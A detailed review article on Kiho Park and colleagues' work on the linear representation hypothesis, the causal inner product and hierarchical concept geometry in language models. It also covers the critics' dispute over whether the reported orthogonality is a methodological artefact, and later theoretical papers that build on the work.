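# Reception and influence of Kiho Park's research on the geometry of language model representations

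## What Park and co-authors defined, proved and measured

Kiho Park is a statistician who studies how large language models represent meaning. A language model turns text into vectors, long lists of numbers, and uses them to predict the next word. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents concepts as directions in its vector spaces, so that one fixed direction leads from male to female words and another from English to French. The idea became prominent in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues observed that the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly parallel to the vector from "king" to "queen". If the same holds in large models, simple linear algebra is enough to determine what a model is about to write and to change it.

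Different groups of researchers, however, meant different things by "linear". In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch gave definitions of the term for concepts with two contrasting values, such as male and female. Park, Choe, Veitch and Yibo Jiang then addressed categories and hierarchies, such as the relation between "animal", "mammal" and "dog", in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024).

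### The softmax model and three senses of "linear"

Both papers concern the last step of a language model. The model maps a text x to an embedding vector λ(x), which stands for the whole context. Each candidate word y has an unembedding vector γ(y) of the same length d. The product of the two vectors is the word's score, and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y′)), with the sum over all words y′.

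Suppose the context is "Long live the". Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum, and the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Most of the first paper follows from this line, which relates the difference between two word vectors to the odds the model assigns to the two words.

Park and colleagues found three senses of "linear" in earlier work. In the subspace sense, γ(queen) − γ(king) points the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man) and all similar differences. In the measurement sense, a linear function called a probe can read a concept, such as whether the next word is female, from a model's internal vectors. In the intervention sense, adding a fixed "steering vector" to the model's internal state changes the output from "king" to "queen", ideally without changing anything else. A direction that works in one of these senses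 may not work in the others.

The paper treats a concept as any factor that one can vary in isolation. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for the concept male⇒female, since they differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

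A concept W then has an *unembedding representation* γ̄_W if the difference within every counterfactual pair is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. Substituting this into the equation for the odds gives αλ(x)ᵀγ̄_W as the log odds of "queen" over "king", where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. This is a linear probe with the same direction for every pair. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for language fitted to data would pick up some information about gender, but γ̄_W would not.

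The steering side needs pairs of contexts instead of pairs of words, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Their embedding vectors should differ in what they imply about gender and in nothing that is causally separable from it. If all such differences share a direction λ̄_W, that direction is the *embedding representation*. Park and colleagues show that it satisfies

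λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for every Z causally separable with W.

Adding a multiple of λ̄_W to the context therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" and leaves the odds of "roi" over "king" unchanged. The guarantee covers only the odds within a pair, not the probability of "queen" among all the words in the vocabulary, a gap Park returned to two years later.

### Why training does not fix an inner product

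Researchers often go further and ask how similar two concept directions are, or project one onto another. Both operations need an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles, and the usual choice is the Euclidean one. Park and colleagues object that training gives no reason for this choice. Take any invertible matrix A and any constant vector β, and replace

γ(y) → Aγ(y) + β, λ(x) → A⁻ᵀλ(x).

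The score of each word becomes λ(x)ᵀγ(y) plus a term that is the same for every word, and the softmax cancels that term. The predictions stay the same, but the angles between word vectors change. For example, in two dimensions, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every context vector turns these two directions into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose dot product is 3 rather than 0. The training objective depends on the vectors only through the predicted probabilities, so its value is the same for both versions. Initialisation or the optimiser might still favour one, a possibility the authors raise when they discuss their measurements.

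Park and colleagues choose a *causal inner product*, under which the directions of causally separable concepts, such as gender and language, are always orthogonal. It has the form ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix. They impose this orthogonality as a condition rather than discovering it in the model. Whether a single M can meet the condition for all separable concepts at once is an empirical question.

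If M defines an inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal, the unification theorem gives λ̄_W = Mγ̄_W, so multiplying a concept's word-side direction by M gives its steering direction. When γ̄_W and the separable γ̄_Z together span the space, the steering direction is the only direction that has a positive product with γ̄_W and a zero product with every separable γ̄_Z. The proof shows that Mγ̄_W has both properties. The theorem lets researchers compute steering directions from pairs of words, which are easier to collect than pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept.

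To find M, Park and co-authors add the assumption that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Formally, λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are independent for causally separable W and Z, although the proof only requires the two products to be uncorrelated. The assumption concerns the word list, not running text, where gender and language may well correlate.

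Now let the columns of a matrix G be the directions of d mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length one under the causal inner product. Orthogonality means GᵀMG = I, and so M⁻¹ = GGᵀ. The absence of correlation means that GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is diagonal. Call this diagonal matrix D⁻¹. Combining the two gives

Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ.

With D = I, the right-hand side is GGᵀ, which equals M⁻¹. The working formula is therefore M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors.

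Park and colleagues set D = I for convenience. A positive definite matrix has d(d−1)/2 + d free entries, and orthogonality fixes only d(d−1)/2 of them. They state that they know no principle for choosing the remaining d. The theorem also assumes that there are d concepts, each of which can vary independently of every other, and d is 4,096 in the model they tested.

Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the word vectors, which means changing coordinates linearly so that their covariance is the identity. In the new coordinates, the causal inner product is the Euclidean inner product, and the same vector serves as a concept's probe and its steering vector.

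### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They took 22 concepts from a standard analogy test set, mostly grammatical ones such as verb⇒past tense, and added four language pairs and a contrast between frequent and infrequent words. Each concept had between 4 and 63 usable word pairs, with 11 for male⇒female. The numbers are small partly because LLaMA-2 splits some words, such as "princess", into two tokens, so they have no vector of their own.

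For each concept, Park and co-authors estimated γ̄_W by averaging the differences within the counterfactual pairs. They then left out one pair at a time and projected its difference onto the average of the rest. For comparison, they also projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the counterfactual pairs lined up with their concept's direction far better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs like "bus" and "seats", which shows that averaging a handful of differences does not produce a direction for every relation.

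The inner products between the 27 directions are mostly near zero, but a heatmap shows blocks of larger values along the diagonal. The ten verb concepts overlap with one another, and so do the four language pairs, as expected for concepts that are not separable. Capitalisation overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish capitalise by similar rules while German capitalises all nouns.

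The Euclidean inner product worked better in LLaMA-2 than the theory suggests, since most separable concepts were roughly orthogonal under it too. Whitening still helped, for instance by removing large overlaps between word frequency and many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, the Euclidean product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. An appendix confirms that the projections λ̄_Wᵀγ and λ̄_Zᵀγ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary for separable concepts. With M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, that correlation is algebraically equal to the heatmap entry up to scale, so the check adds no separate evidence for the assumption.

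Directions estimated from word pairs alone also worked as probes. The French⇒Spanish direction separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male⇒female direction did not predict a passage's language.

For the intervention test the authors collected contexts after which LLaMA-2 ranks "king" first, and added αCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W for male⇒female, with α from 0 to 0.4. The log odds of "queen" over "king" rose and those of "King" over "king" hardly moved. Much of this is again the heatmap in another form, because the shift in log odds is α times a fixed product of vectors, whatever the context. More telling is which word comes out on top of the whole vocabulary:

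| Context | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| "The prince matured and eventually became the" | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" | king | king | her | woman | woman |

The token "em" begins words like "emperor". In the last context, "queen" never ranks higher than second, although the words that overtake it are also female. These examples illustrate a single concept and do not measure how often steering succeeds.

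### From directions to vectors, and from categories to hierarchies

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. For example, no word is just like "dog" except for not being an animal. Park and colleagues therefore describe an attribute such as "animal" by the set of words that have it. They call one attribute subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's, so "mammal" is subordinate to "animal".

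They also tighten the definition of a linear representation. Moving a context along the direction for "animal" must raise the probability of an animal word without affecting causally separable concepts, and now it must not affect subordinate concepts either. Otherwise the direction would mix "animal" with, say, "mammal".

This extra requirement gives the direction a length. If "dog" had a larger product with the animal direction than "cat", pushing towards "animal" would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat", which would violate the definition. So all animal words must have the same product with the direction, and all other words must share a second value. Adding the same vector to every word vector doesn't change the softmax output, so the second value can be set to zero. The animal words then share a single positive product b, and scaling the direction to length b gives a vector,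 ℓ̄_animal. The projection of any animal word onto this vector is ℓ̄_animal itself.

Feature vectors can be combined to represent a categorical concept, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, as a polytope, the shape whose corners are the vectors of the concept's values. If the model can produce any distribution over the values, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four.

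The result that drew most attention later is hierarchical orthogonality. For a broad concept w and a narrower concept z inside it,

ℓ̄_w ⊥ ℓ̄_z − ℓ̄_w.

With w = animal and z = mammal, the difference ℓ̄_mammal − ℓ̄_animal moves probability from other animals to mammals. Adding ℓ̄_animal must not affect this contrast, because the contrast is subordinate to "animal". The difference is therefore orthogonal to ℓ̄_animal under the causal inner product. By the same reasoning, the vector for "dog" is the sum of ℓ̄_animal, a step from animal to mammal and a step from mammal to dog, all orthogonal to one another. Birds and mammals share the first component, so their vectors should be similar. These results assume that exact vector representations exist, which Park and co-authors do not try to prove.

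### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They estimated vectors for more than 900 noun and verb concepts in Gemma-2B and repeated the noun analysis in LLaMA-3-8B. After whitening the word vectors, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which the words of a class project to nearly the same value. Averaging the word vectors gave noisier results.

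To test whether such vectors exist, they fitted each one on 70% of a concept's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. In theory, the held-out words should score 1 and random words 0. The average scores were close to these values for most concepts.

They then added the vector for a broad contrast to the embedding vectors and recorded how log odds changed. On average, the plant⇒animal vector raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 but changed those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The fluid⇒solid vector shifted the log odds for its own contrast by 9.83, and for the narrower contrast between crystals and foods by 0.38. These averages fit the theory well. Individual words fit it less closely, since the standard deviation for mammals and reptiles was 1.22, enough to multiply or divide the odds between two words by more than three.

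Similarities between vectors followed distances in the WordNet tree, and siblings such as "bird" and "mammal" were clearly similar. The cosine between a parent's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero across the hierarchy. It moved away from zero when the authors substituted a random parent, or when they skipped the whitening and kept the Euclidean inner product. The revised paper adds controls with shuffled word vectors and split word lists, which are relevant to a later dispute over where the orthogonality comes from. All these results hold for the final layer only.

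### Early reception and later papers

The hierarchy paper won the $1,000 first prize at the ICML 2024 Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability, which had accepted 93 papers. Park and colleagues then presented it at ICLR 2025 as an oral, a format reserved for the top 1.8% of submissions. The earlier paper had appeared as a poster at ICML 2024, according to Park's list of papers.

Park has since co-written two more papers on the subject. The first concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches a concept people can recognise. A standard SAE treats "animal" and "mammal" as unrelated entries. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attached a small SAE to each entry of a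 larger one and ran it only when that entry was active, so that "corgi" becomes "dog" plus a correction. Their version reconstructed the internal vectors of Gemma 2-2B more accurately than a standard SAE.

In the second paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) revise the account of steering. They point out that holding log odds constant within chosen pairs does not keep probabilities stable, because every other word also enters the softmax sum. Their method, dual steering, adds the probe vector to the average word vector that the model predicts, E[γ | λ], rather than to λ. For a small step, this means multiplying the probe by the inverse of Cov[γ | λ], the covariance of the word vectors under the model's current prediction, before adding it to λ. The 2024 method has the same form but uses one fixed covariance for the whole vocabulary. In Gemma-3-4B and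 an image-text model, dual steering changed unrelated outputs less than ordinary steering.

Park's dissertation, *The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), brings together the causal inner product, the work on hierarchies, and dual steering. Park began the doctorate at the University of Chicago in 2021, with Victor Veitch as adviser.

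## The dispute over whether the orthogonality comes from meaning or from the method

Park and colleagues attribute hierarchical orthogonality to the way language models organise meaning. Critics proposed that whitening, high dimension and the way the researchers estimate their vectors would produce the same right angles for any lists of words. The two sides debated this publicly from 2024 into 2025, and Park and co-authors added new controls to the hierarchy paper as a result.

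### Emotion words and nonsense categories

Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots started the dispute in 2024 by running the code from Park and coauthors on two new sets of words. The first set contained emotion words, which ChatGPT sorted into joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The second contained five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated words each. One category began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

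Both sets reproduced the patterns in the published figures. Joy words scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although Golechha and Schoots expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. The nonsense categories showed the same right angles as the animal categories and formed an equally tidy simplex in a three-dimensional projection.

Golechha and Schoots attribute the orthogonality to high dimension. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Gemma-2B's vectors have 2,048 coordinates, so a typical chance cosine is 1/√2048, or about 0.022. Simplices also arise easily by chance, since any three points form one unless they lie on a line, and any four unless they lie in a plane. A few category vectors in 2,048 dimensions will practically never line up like that.

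One reader suspected that ChatGPT's "random" words were not very random, and Golechha agreed that most of them name objects or organisms. The reader repeated the test with tokens drawn from Gemma's own vocabulary. Simplices appeared again, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, and the two-dimensional pattern was less clear. The reader gave no measurements, so this only hints that the size of the vectors might reflect structure learned in training.

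Other readers agreed with the critics. One compared the plots to saliency maps, which are images meant to show which parts of an input influence a network's output, and some of which fail basic sanity checks. Another asked whether Park and colleagues had run any shuffled controls, which are routine in other sciences.

### Park's reply

Park replied on 13 October 2024, conceding that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointing to a revised version of the paper. The revision adds three tests of hierarchical orthogonality. The first replaces a concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The second shuffles the word vectors, so that "dog" may receive the vector of "sandwich". The third estimates each concept from its own sample of words, so that the list for "mammal" is no longer fully contained in the list for "animal".

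Park also objected to the joy and sadness plot. Golechha and Schoots had built its axes from the vectors for sadness and for all emotions, without estimating a vector for joy, so the plot could not show how the joy and sadness vectors relate. In a later email exchange, Park and co-authors added that joy and sadness are causally separable. Some contexts should make words for both more likely, so the theory does not require the two vectors to point in opposite directions.

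Whether the two concepts are separable is debatable. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a word would have to be able to express both at once. "Nostalgia", which ChatGPT filed under sadness, arguably does, but most emotion words do not. The theory offers a simpler explanation of the plot, which is that any word outside a category should score zero on its axis, whether the word is "bliss" or "table". Park and colleagues would therefore predict that joy words fall near zero, but nonsense words do too, so the result is weak evidence either way.

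Golechha and Schoots were still worried about steering, and argued that if opposites are orthogonal, one vector can't push a model both towards joy and away from sadness. This is true of the sadness vector alone, since subtracting it makes sad words less likely without favouring joyful words over neutral ones. But the theory represents a contrast as the difference between two vectors. Adding ℓ̄_joy − ℓ̄_sadness raises the score of joy words by ‖ℓ̄_joy‖² and lowers that of sadness words by ‖ℓ̄_sadness‖², and subtracting it does the reverse. Orthogonality therefore does not prevent steering in both directions, if the vectors fit words as the theory predicts.

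### A made-up hierarchy and untrained word vectors

Golechha and Schoots published a longer critique in December 2024 with Lucius Bushnaq, Euan Ong and Neeraj Kayal. Ong had already begun similar experiments with random word vectors and made-up hierarchies. The critique became an ICLR 2025 blogpost, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Its abstract calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

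Its central example is a language with six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space. If there are no more words than dimensions, whitening can make all the word vectors orthogonal to one another, whatever they were before. Now invent a hierarchy: a, b and c are "bleggs", d, e and f are "rubes", and a alone is a "lant". The critics set ℓ_blegg = a + b + c and ℓ_lant = a, and state that the blegg vector is orthogonal to the step from blegg to lant. With vectors of length one, the sum they print does not give that result:

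ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1 − 3 = −2.

Replacing the sum with an average, ℓ_blegg = (a + b + c)/3, repairs the example:

ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The average also has the length the theory requires, since its inner product with each blegg word equals its own squared length, 1/3. The argument therefore holds despite the slip, and a meaningless hierarchy satisfies hierarchical orthogonality exactly. Park's whitening also subtracts the mean word vector, so six vectors in six dimensions can no longer all be orthogonal. But the subtraction lowers all the inner products between such averages by the same amount, so the difference in the last equation stays at zero.

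Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its word vectors cannot all be orthogonal. The critics argue that they will still be nearly so, because random vectors in high dimensions are. Whitening leads to a similar conclusion without assuming randomness. If g and g′ are whitened vectors of two words drawn independently from the vocabulary, their covariance is the identity matrix I, and

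E‖g‖² = trace(I) = d, E(g · g′)² = trace(I²) = d.

A typical inner product is therefore about √d, and the average squared length is d, so their ratio is 1/√d, again about 0.022, for both trained and untrained vectors. This is an average over the whole vocabulary, so a few hundred animal words can still point in similar directions.

The critics also replaced Gemma's word vectors with a random matrix and again obtained the orthogonality plot and the polytopes. On their conference poster, Golechha and colleagues concluded that random data give similar results and that this undermines the paper. They presented it at the meeting where Park and colleagues gave their talk, on 25 April 2025. In the talk, Park and colleagues maintained that models represent hierarchy as orthogonality, and their slides showed the trained vectors beside shuffled ones.

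One reader of the December critique asked why anyone would expect the original plot of animal and mammal words to look different. Every mammal word is also on the animal list, so it helps determine both axes and lands in the upper right almost automatically. The reader then found in the code that the vertical axis is the mammal vector minus its component along the animal vector, so the axes are perpendicular by construction. Hierarchical orthogonality would instead appear in this plot as a vertical step from the tip of the animal vector to the tip of the mammal vector.

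The nonsense plot was bound to resemble the original because it uses the same construction, with all the nonsense words on one axis and one category on the other. The resemblance shows that this kind of plot is a poor test, but trained word vectors may still have structure.

### What the controls can detect

The claim ℓ̄_w ⊥ ℓ̄_z − ℓ̄_w is the same as

ℓ̄_w · ℓ̄_z = ‖ℓ̄_w‖².

So "mammal" must contain exactly as much of the animal vector as "animal" itself does. Two unrelated vectors fail this condition, because their dot product is near zero while ‖ℓ̄_w‖² is not. High dimension alone therefore can't explain the WordNet result. The blegg example works because the child's word was also used to compute the parent's vector.

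This makes the random-parent control easy to predict. For a random concept r with ℓ̄_z · ℓ̄_r ≈ 0,

cos(ℓ̄_z − ℓ̄_r, ℓ̄_r) ≈ −‖ℓ̄_r‖ / √(‖ℓ̄_z‖² + ‖ℓ̄_r‖²),

which is about −0.71 if the two vectors are equally long. Park and colleagues took their non-zero values as a sign that the orthogonality is not merely a by-product of high dimension. That is correct as far as it goes, but the invented hierarchy of bleggs and lants would pass the same test. The control says little about meaning.

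Shuffling the word vectors removes the meaning but keeps the lists, so every word under "mammal" is still under "animal". If the shuffled vectors are orthonormal, the parent has N words, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors, then each child word's vector has an inner product of 1/N with the parent's vector. The child's average has the same inner product, which equals the squared length of the parent's vector. The difference between the child's and parent's vectors is therefore orthogonal to the parent's vector for any lists nested in this way. Park and colleagues reported the same result in their shuffled data and explained in an appendix why set inclusion produces it. The critics were right that orthogonality measured with nested lists is not evidence of meaning.

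The split-data control removes the nesting. Take three words for the child and nine different words for the parent, again with orthonormal vectors. Now ℓ̄_w · ℓ̄_z = 0, ‖ℓ̄_w‖ = 1/3 and ‖ℓ̄_z − ℓ̄_w‖ = √(1/3 + 1/9) = 2/3, which gives

cos(ℓ̄_z − ℓ̄_w, ℓ̄_w) = −(1/9) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5.

But if animal words share a learned component, separate samples of them yield similar animal vectors, and the cosine can stay near zero. Unlike the other two controls, this one can distinguish learned structure from set inclusion.

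Park and colleagues drew 70% of the words independently for each concept, so the parent and child lists were only partly separate. If the word vectors are orthonormal and the overlap is average, ℓ̄_w · ℓ̄_z is still 1/N, but ‖ℓ̄_w‖² rises to 1/(0.7N) because the parent's vector averages fewer words. The cosine then becomes negative, at about −0.16 if the child holds a quarter of the parent's words and −0.24 if it holds half. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because they assume plain averages, whereas Park and colleagues used a form of linear discriminant analysis.

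| Word vectors | Parent | Word lists | Expected cosine if words are unrelated | Result in Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | True | Nested | 0 | Near 0 |
| Trained | Random | Full lists | About −0.71 for equal lengths | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | True | Nested | 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | True | Independent 70% samples | −0.16 to −0.24 | Around −0.2 |
| Trained | True | Independent 70% samples | −0.16 to −0.24 | Near 0 |

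Only the last row differs from what unrelated words would give. The value of −0.2 is the only number Park and colleagues state for these controls, and the rest of their evidence is in plots. They call this value highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space. Its magnitude is about nine times the chance cosine of 0.022, but it is also close to the value expected from partial overlap. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison in LLaMA-3-8B.

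The December critique had set a different threshold, under which the inner products would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to beat chance. That threshold suits a claim that two concept vectors are orthogonal to each other. But when a parent vector and a child-minus-parent difference are estimated from independent samples, chance gives a clearly negative cosine, so a value near zero already differs from chance.

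The split-data result still supports less than the paper's title suggests. A shared "animal" component would make any subset of animals pass the control, even animals whose names begin with the letters A to M. The control shows that the words of a class share something in the trained vectors, but it does not show that the model treats "mammal" as a natural division of animals.

Sibling categories provide better evidence for the finer divisions. "Bird" and "mammal" have separate word lists, so nesting can't explain why their vectors are similar, and shuffling nearly eliminates the similarity. Parent and child categories remain similar after shuffling because their lists overlap.

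Held-out words also help settle the dispute over the simplices. Park had replied that the contribution lay in the lengths of the vectors, which imply that a category's words should gather at its corner. But a word used to compute an average will sit at the corner even if the category is nonsense. If m word vectors are orthonormal, each one's inner product with their average is 1/m, which is also the squared length of that average. A held-out word from a nonsense category has an inner product of zero with the average. In the WordNet test, held-out words scored close to 1 for most concepts, and shuffling the vectors brought those scores down to about 0. The held-out projections therefore reflect something the model learned, which a tidy simplex made of the fitting words cannot show.

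### Later assessments

Lee, Canby and colleagues discuss the dispute in a footnote in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026). They write that the critics' finding about random concepts weakened the claims of orthogonality. On the comparison with random parents, they reach the conclusion derived above that, because a random vector is nearly orthogonal to the one for "mammal", the contrast "largely reduces to the trivial observation" that the random vector has a non-zero length. They add that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not causally separable.

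Both points hold, but the footnote leaves out the shuffled and split-data controls. The shuffled control would have strengthened the survey's case, since it shows that orthogonality can appear without meaning. The split-data control is the main evidence against dismissing the WordNet result as an artefact. Elsewhere in the survey, Lee and colleagues list the hierarchy paper among the theoretical and empirical work supporting linear representations, and they count its results for broader and narrower terms in LLaMA-3-8B as positive evidence.

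*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (May 2026) uses how often words appear near one another in training text to predict the geometry of word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from these patterns. It predicts that, for symmetric parts of the WordNet tree, the principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) separate broad branches first and finer ones later. The same pattern appears in large language models. The paper concludes that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. On this account, exact orthogonality is the wrong thing to look for, as the critics argue, but the trained vectors do reflect the hierarchy, as Park and colleagues claim.

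## How later theory reused and changed the causal inner product

Park and colleagues showed that the training objective does not determine an inner product, and they chose the causal inner product, which makes causally separable concepts orthogonal. But the Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, and the first theory to build on their paper tried to explain why.

### Why training might favour the Euclidean product

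In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) look for the origin of these representations in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's vectors during training. Two of the five authors, Yibo Jiang and Victor Veitch, also wrote the hierarchy paper with Park, so this is an extension by some of the same researchers rather than an independent test.

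Jiang and colleagues model language with a set of yes-or-no concepts. Each combination of values has its own word, and a context settles some values while leaving others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female. They keep Park's requirement that all word pairs for a concept differ along one direction, and also apply it to pairs of contexts. They call a concept's representation *matched* if the two directions coincide.

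In Park's notation, the two directions match when λ̄_W is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. The condition λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0 for separable concepts then becomes γ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0, which is orthogonality under the Euclidean product. Why training would make the two directions match still needs explaining.

Suppose a context settles that the next word is female. The probability of "king" should then be zero, which a softmax can approach only by pushing the odds of "queen" over "king" up without limit. Let Δ be the difference between two word vectors that differ only in gender, and let f₁ and f₀ be the vectors of contexts that settle the gender as female and male. The relevant part of the loss is

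exp(−Δᵀf₁) + exp(Δᵀf₀).

If f₁ and f₀ stay fixed and point in different directions, Δ keeps growing, and its direction converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends on f₁ and f₀ but not on the word pair, so the differences for all word pairs become parallel.

When the context vectors train as well, they align with the word vectors. The simplest case has one word vector a, one context vector b and the loss exp(−aᵀb). Each small step moves a towards b and b towards a at the same rate, so a + b grows, a − b shrinks, and a and b end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a concept's directions, assuming that the vectors start out orthogonal and equally long, which is nearly true of random vectors in high dimensions.

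Changing the coordinates leaves the objective the same but alters the path of gradient descent, unless the change is a rotation or reflection. Gradient descent can therefore introduce Euclidean geometry that is not part of the objective. However, the theorems cover only one concept in isolation, not all of training.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97 on each side and ranged from 0.973 to 0.990 between the two sides. Different concepts had nearly orthogonal directions even when they were statistically dependent, although the orthogonality theorem covers only independent parts of the concept network. Park's definition fits this result better, because every combination of values has its own word in these simulations, which makes all the concepts causally separable however strongly they correlate.

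Jiang and colleagues also tested matching in LLaMA-2. They averaged the differences between embedding vectors of the same passages in two languages and compared the result with Park's 27 word-side directions. Related concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. This pattern already follows from Park's conditions on steering directions, whichever inner product one prefers. Cosines close to 1 would be evidence for the Euclidean product in particular.

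### What models with the same predictions must share

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) ask whether a linear property found in one model must also appear in every other model that makes the same predictions. They do not consider the role of the optimiser.

Their account has no hidden concepts and no counterfactual pairs. In their place it has questions that one can append to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" A model represents a question q linearly if the vector for a text s followed by q is an affine function of the vector for s alone:

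f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q.

This has to hold only for the components that affect the possible replies. If it does, a linear probe on f(s) can recover the odds of "yes" over "no" that the model would give after reading the question.

Park points out that some changes of coordinates leave a model's predictions unchanged. Earlier work by Roeder and colleagues gives a converse: two models that make the same predictions can differ only by such a change, provided that their vectors have the same dimension and that both the word vectors and the context vectors use the whole space. Marconato and colleagues extend this to models that have different dimensions or leave part of the space unused. In that case, only the components that contribute to the scores must correspond, and the rest can differ arbitrarily.

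Therefore, when the property concerns only the contributing components, either all equivalent models represent a question linearly or none do. The same is true of the paper's versions of the subspace and measurement senses of "linear". Parallel word differences, such as "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest", are guaranteed to stay parallel only within those components.

Euclidean angles do not carry over, because an invertible matrix A can change them. Park's formula does better. Its matrix comes from the model's own word vectors, so it changes along with them:

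(Aa)ᵀ Cov(Aγ)⁻¹ (Ab) = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b.

When both models use the whole space, equal predictions imply equal causal inner products. This is a good reason to prefer Park's product to the Euclidean one when comparing models, but it doesn't favor Park's specific formula over all others, since a covariance that weighted words by their frequency would be just as stable.

Marconato and colleagues note that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the raw vectors, which is puzzling because large distortions in the unused components would hide them. Either trained models use nearly the whole space, or something in the architecture or the optimiser keeps those distortions small.

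### Concept directions from whole prompts

Nguyen and Leng (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025) object to Park's reliance on pairs of single words. Truthfulness has no such pairs, because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. A pair can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Using many pairs, as Park and colleagues did, reduces the ambiguity but does not help with concepts that have no pairs.

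Nguyen and Leng drop counterfactual pairs and causal separability, and define a binary concept as any unit vector in a "canonical space", modelled on the space in which Park's probe and steering vector coincide. To estimate such a vector, they

1. write k pairs of contrasting prompts, such as truthful and untruthful answers to the same question;
2. subtract the model's internal vectors within each pair, which gives differences δ₁, …, δ_k;
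3. map each difference into the canonical space with a matrix Ψ and scale it to length one;
4. treat the results as draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell curve for directions, whose density is proportional to exp(κμᵀx);
5. compute the maximum-likelihood estimate of the central direction μ, which is the normalised sum of the draws, and map it back with Ψ⁻¹.

The matrix Ψ is either the identity or Cov(γ)^½, the map that Park's inner product implies for context vectors. In the last step, Ψ⁻¹ cancels most of Ψ, and the concept direction is proportional to

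Σ δᵢ / ‖Ψδᵢ‖.

The inner product therefore affects only how much weight each pair receives. If the mapped differences are equally long, it has no effect on the direction. Nguyen and Leng found that both choices of Ψ gave nearly the same directions in LLaMA-2, and attributed this to the similar singular values of the centred word matrix. A more direct reason, which follows from the formula, is that reweighting similar differences changes their sum very little.

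They called the method SAND and compared it with principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction of greatest variation among the differences. They used the directions from each method in an existing procedure that answers multiple-choice questions from a model's internal vectors. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | LLaMA-2 models | PCA | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|
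| TruthfulQA | 7B, 13B and 70B, chat | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B, 13B and 70B, base | 59.2 | 64.2 |
| CommonSenseQA | 7B, 13B and 70B, base | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 7B, 13B and 70B, base | 86.4 | 87.3 |
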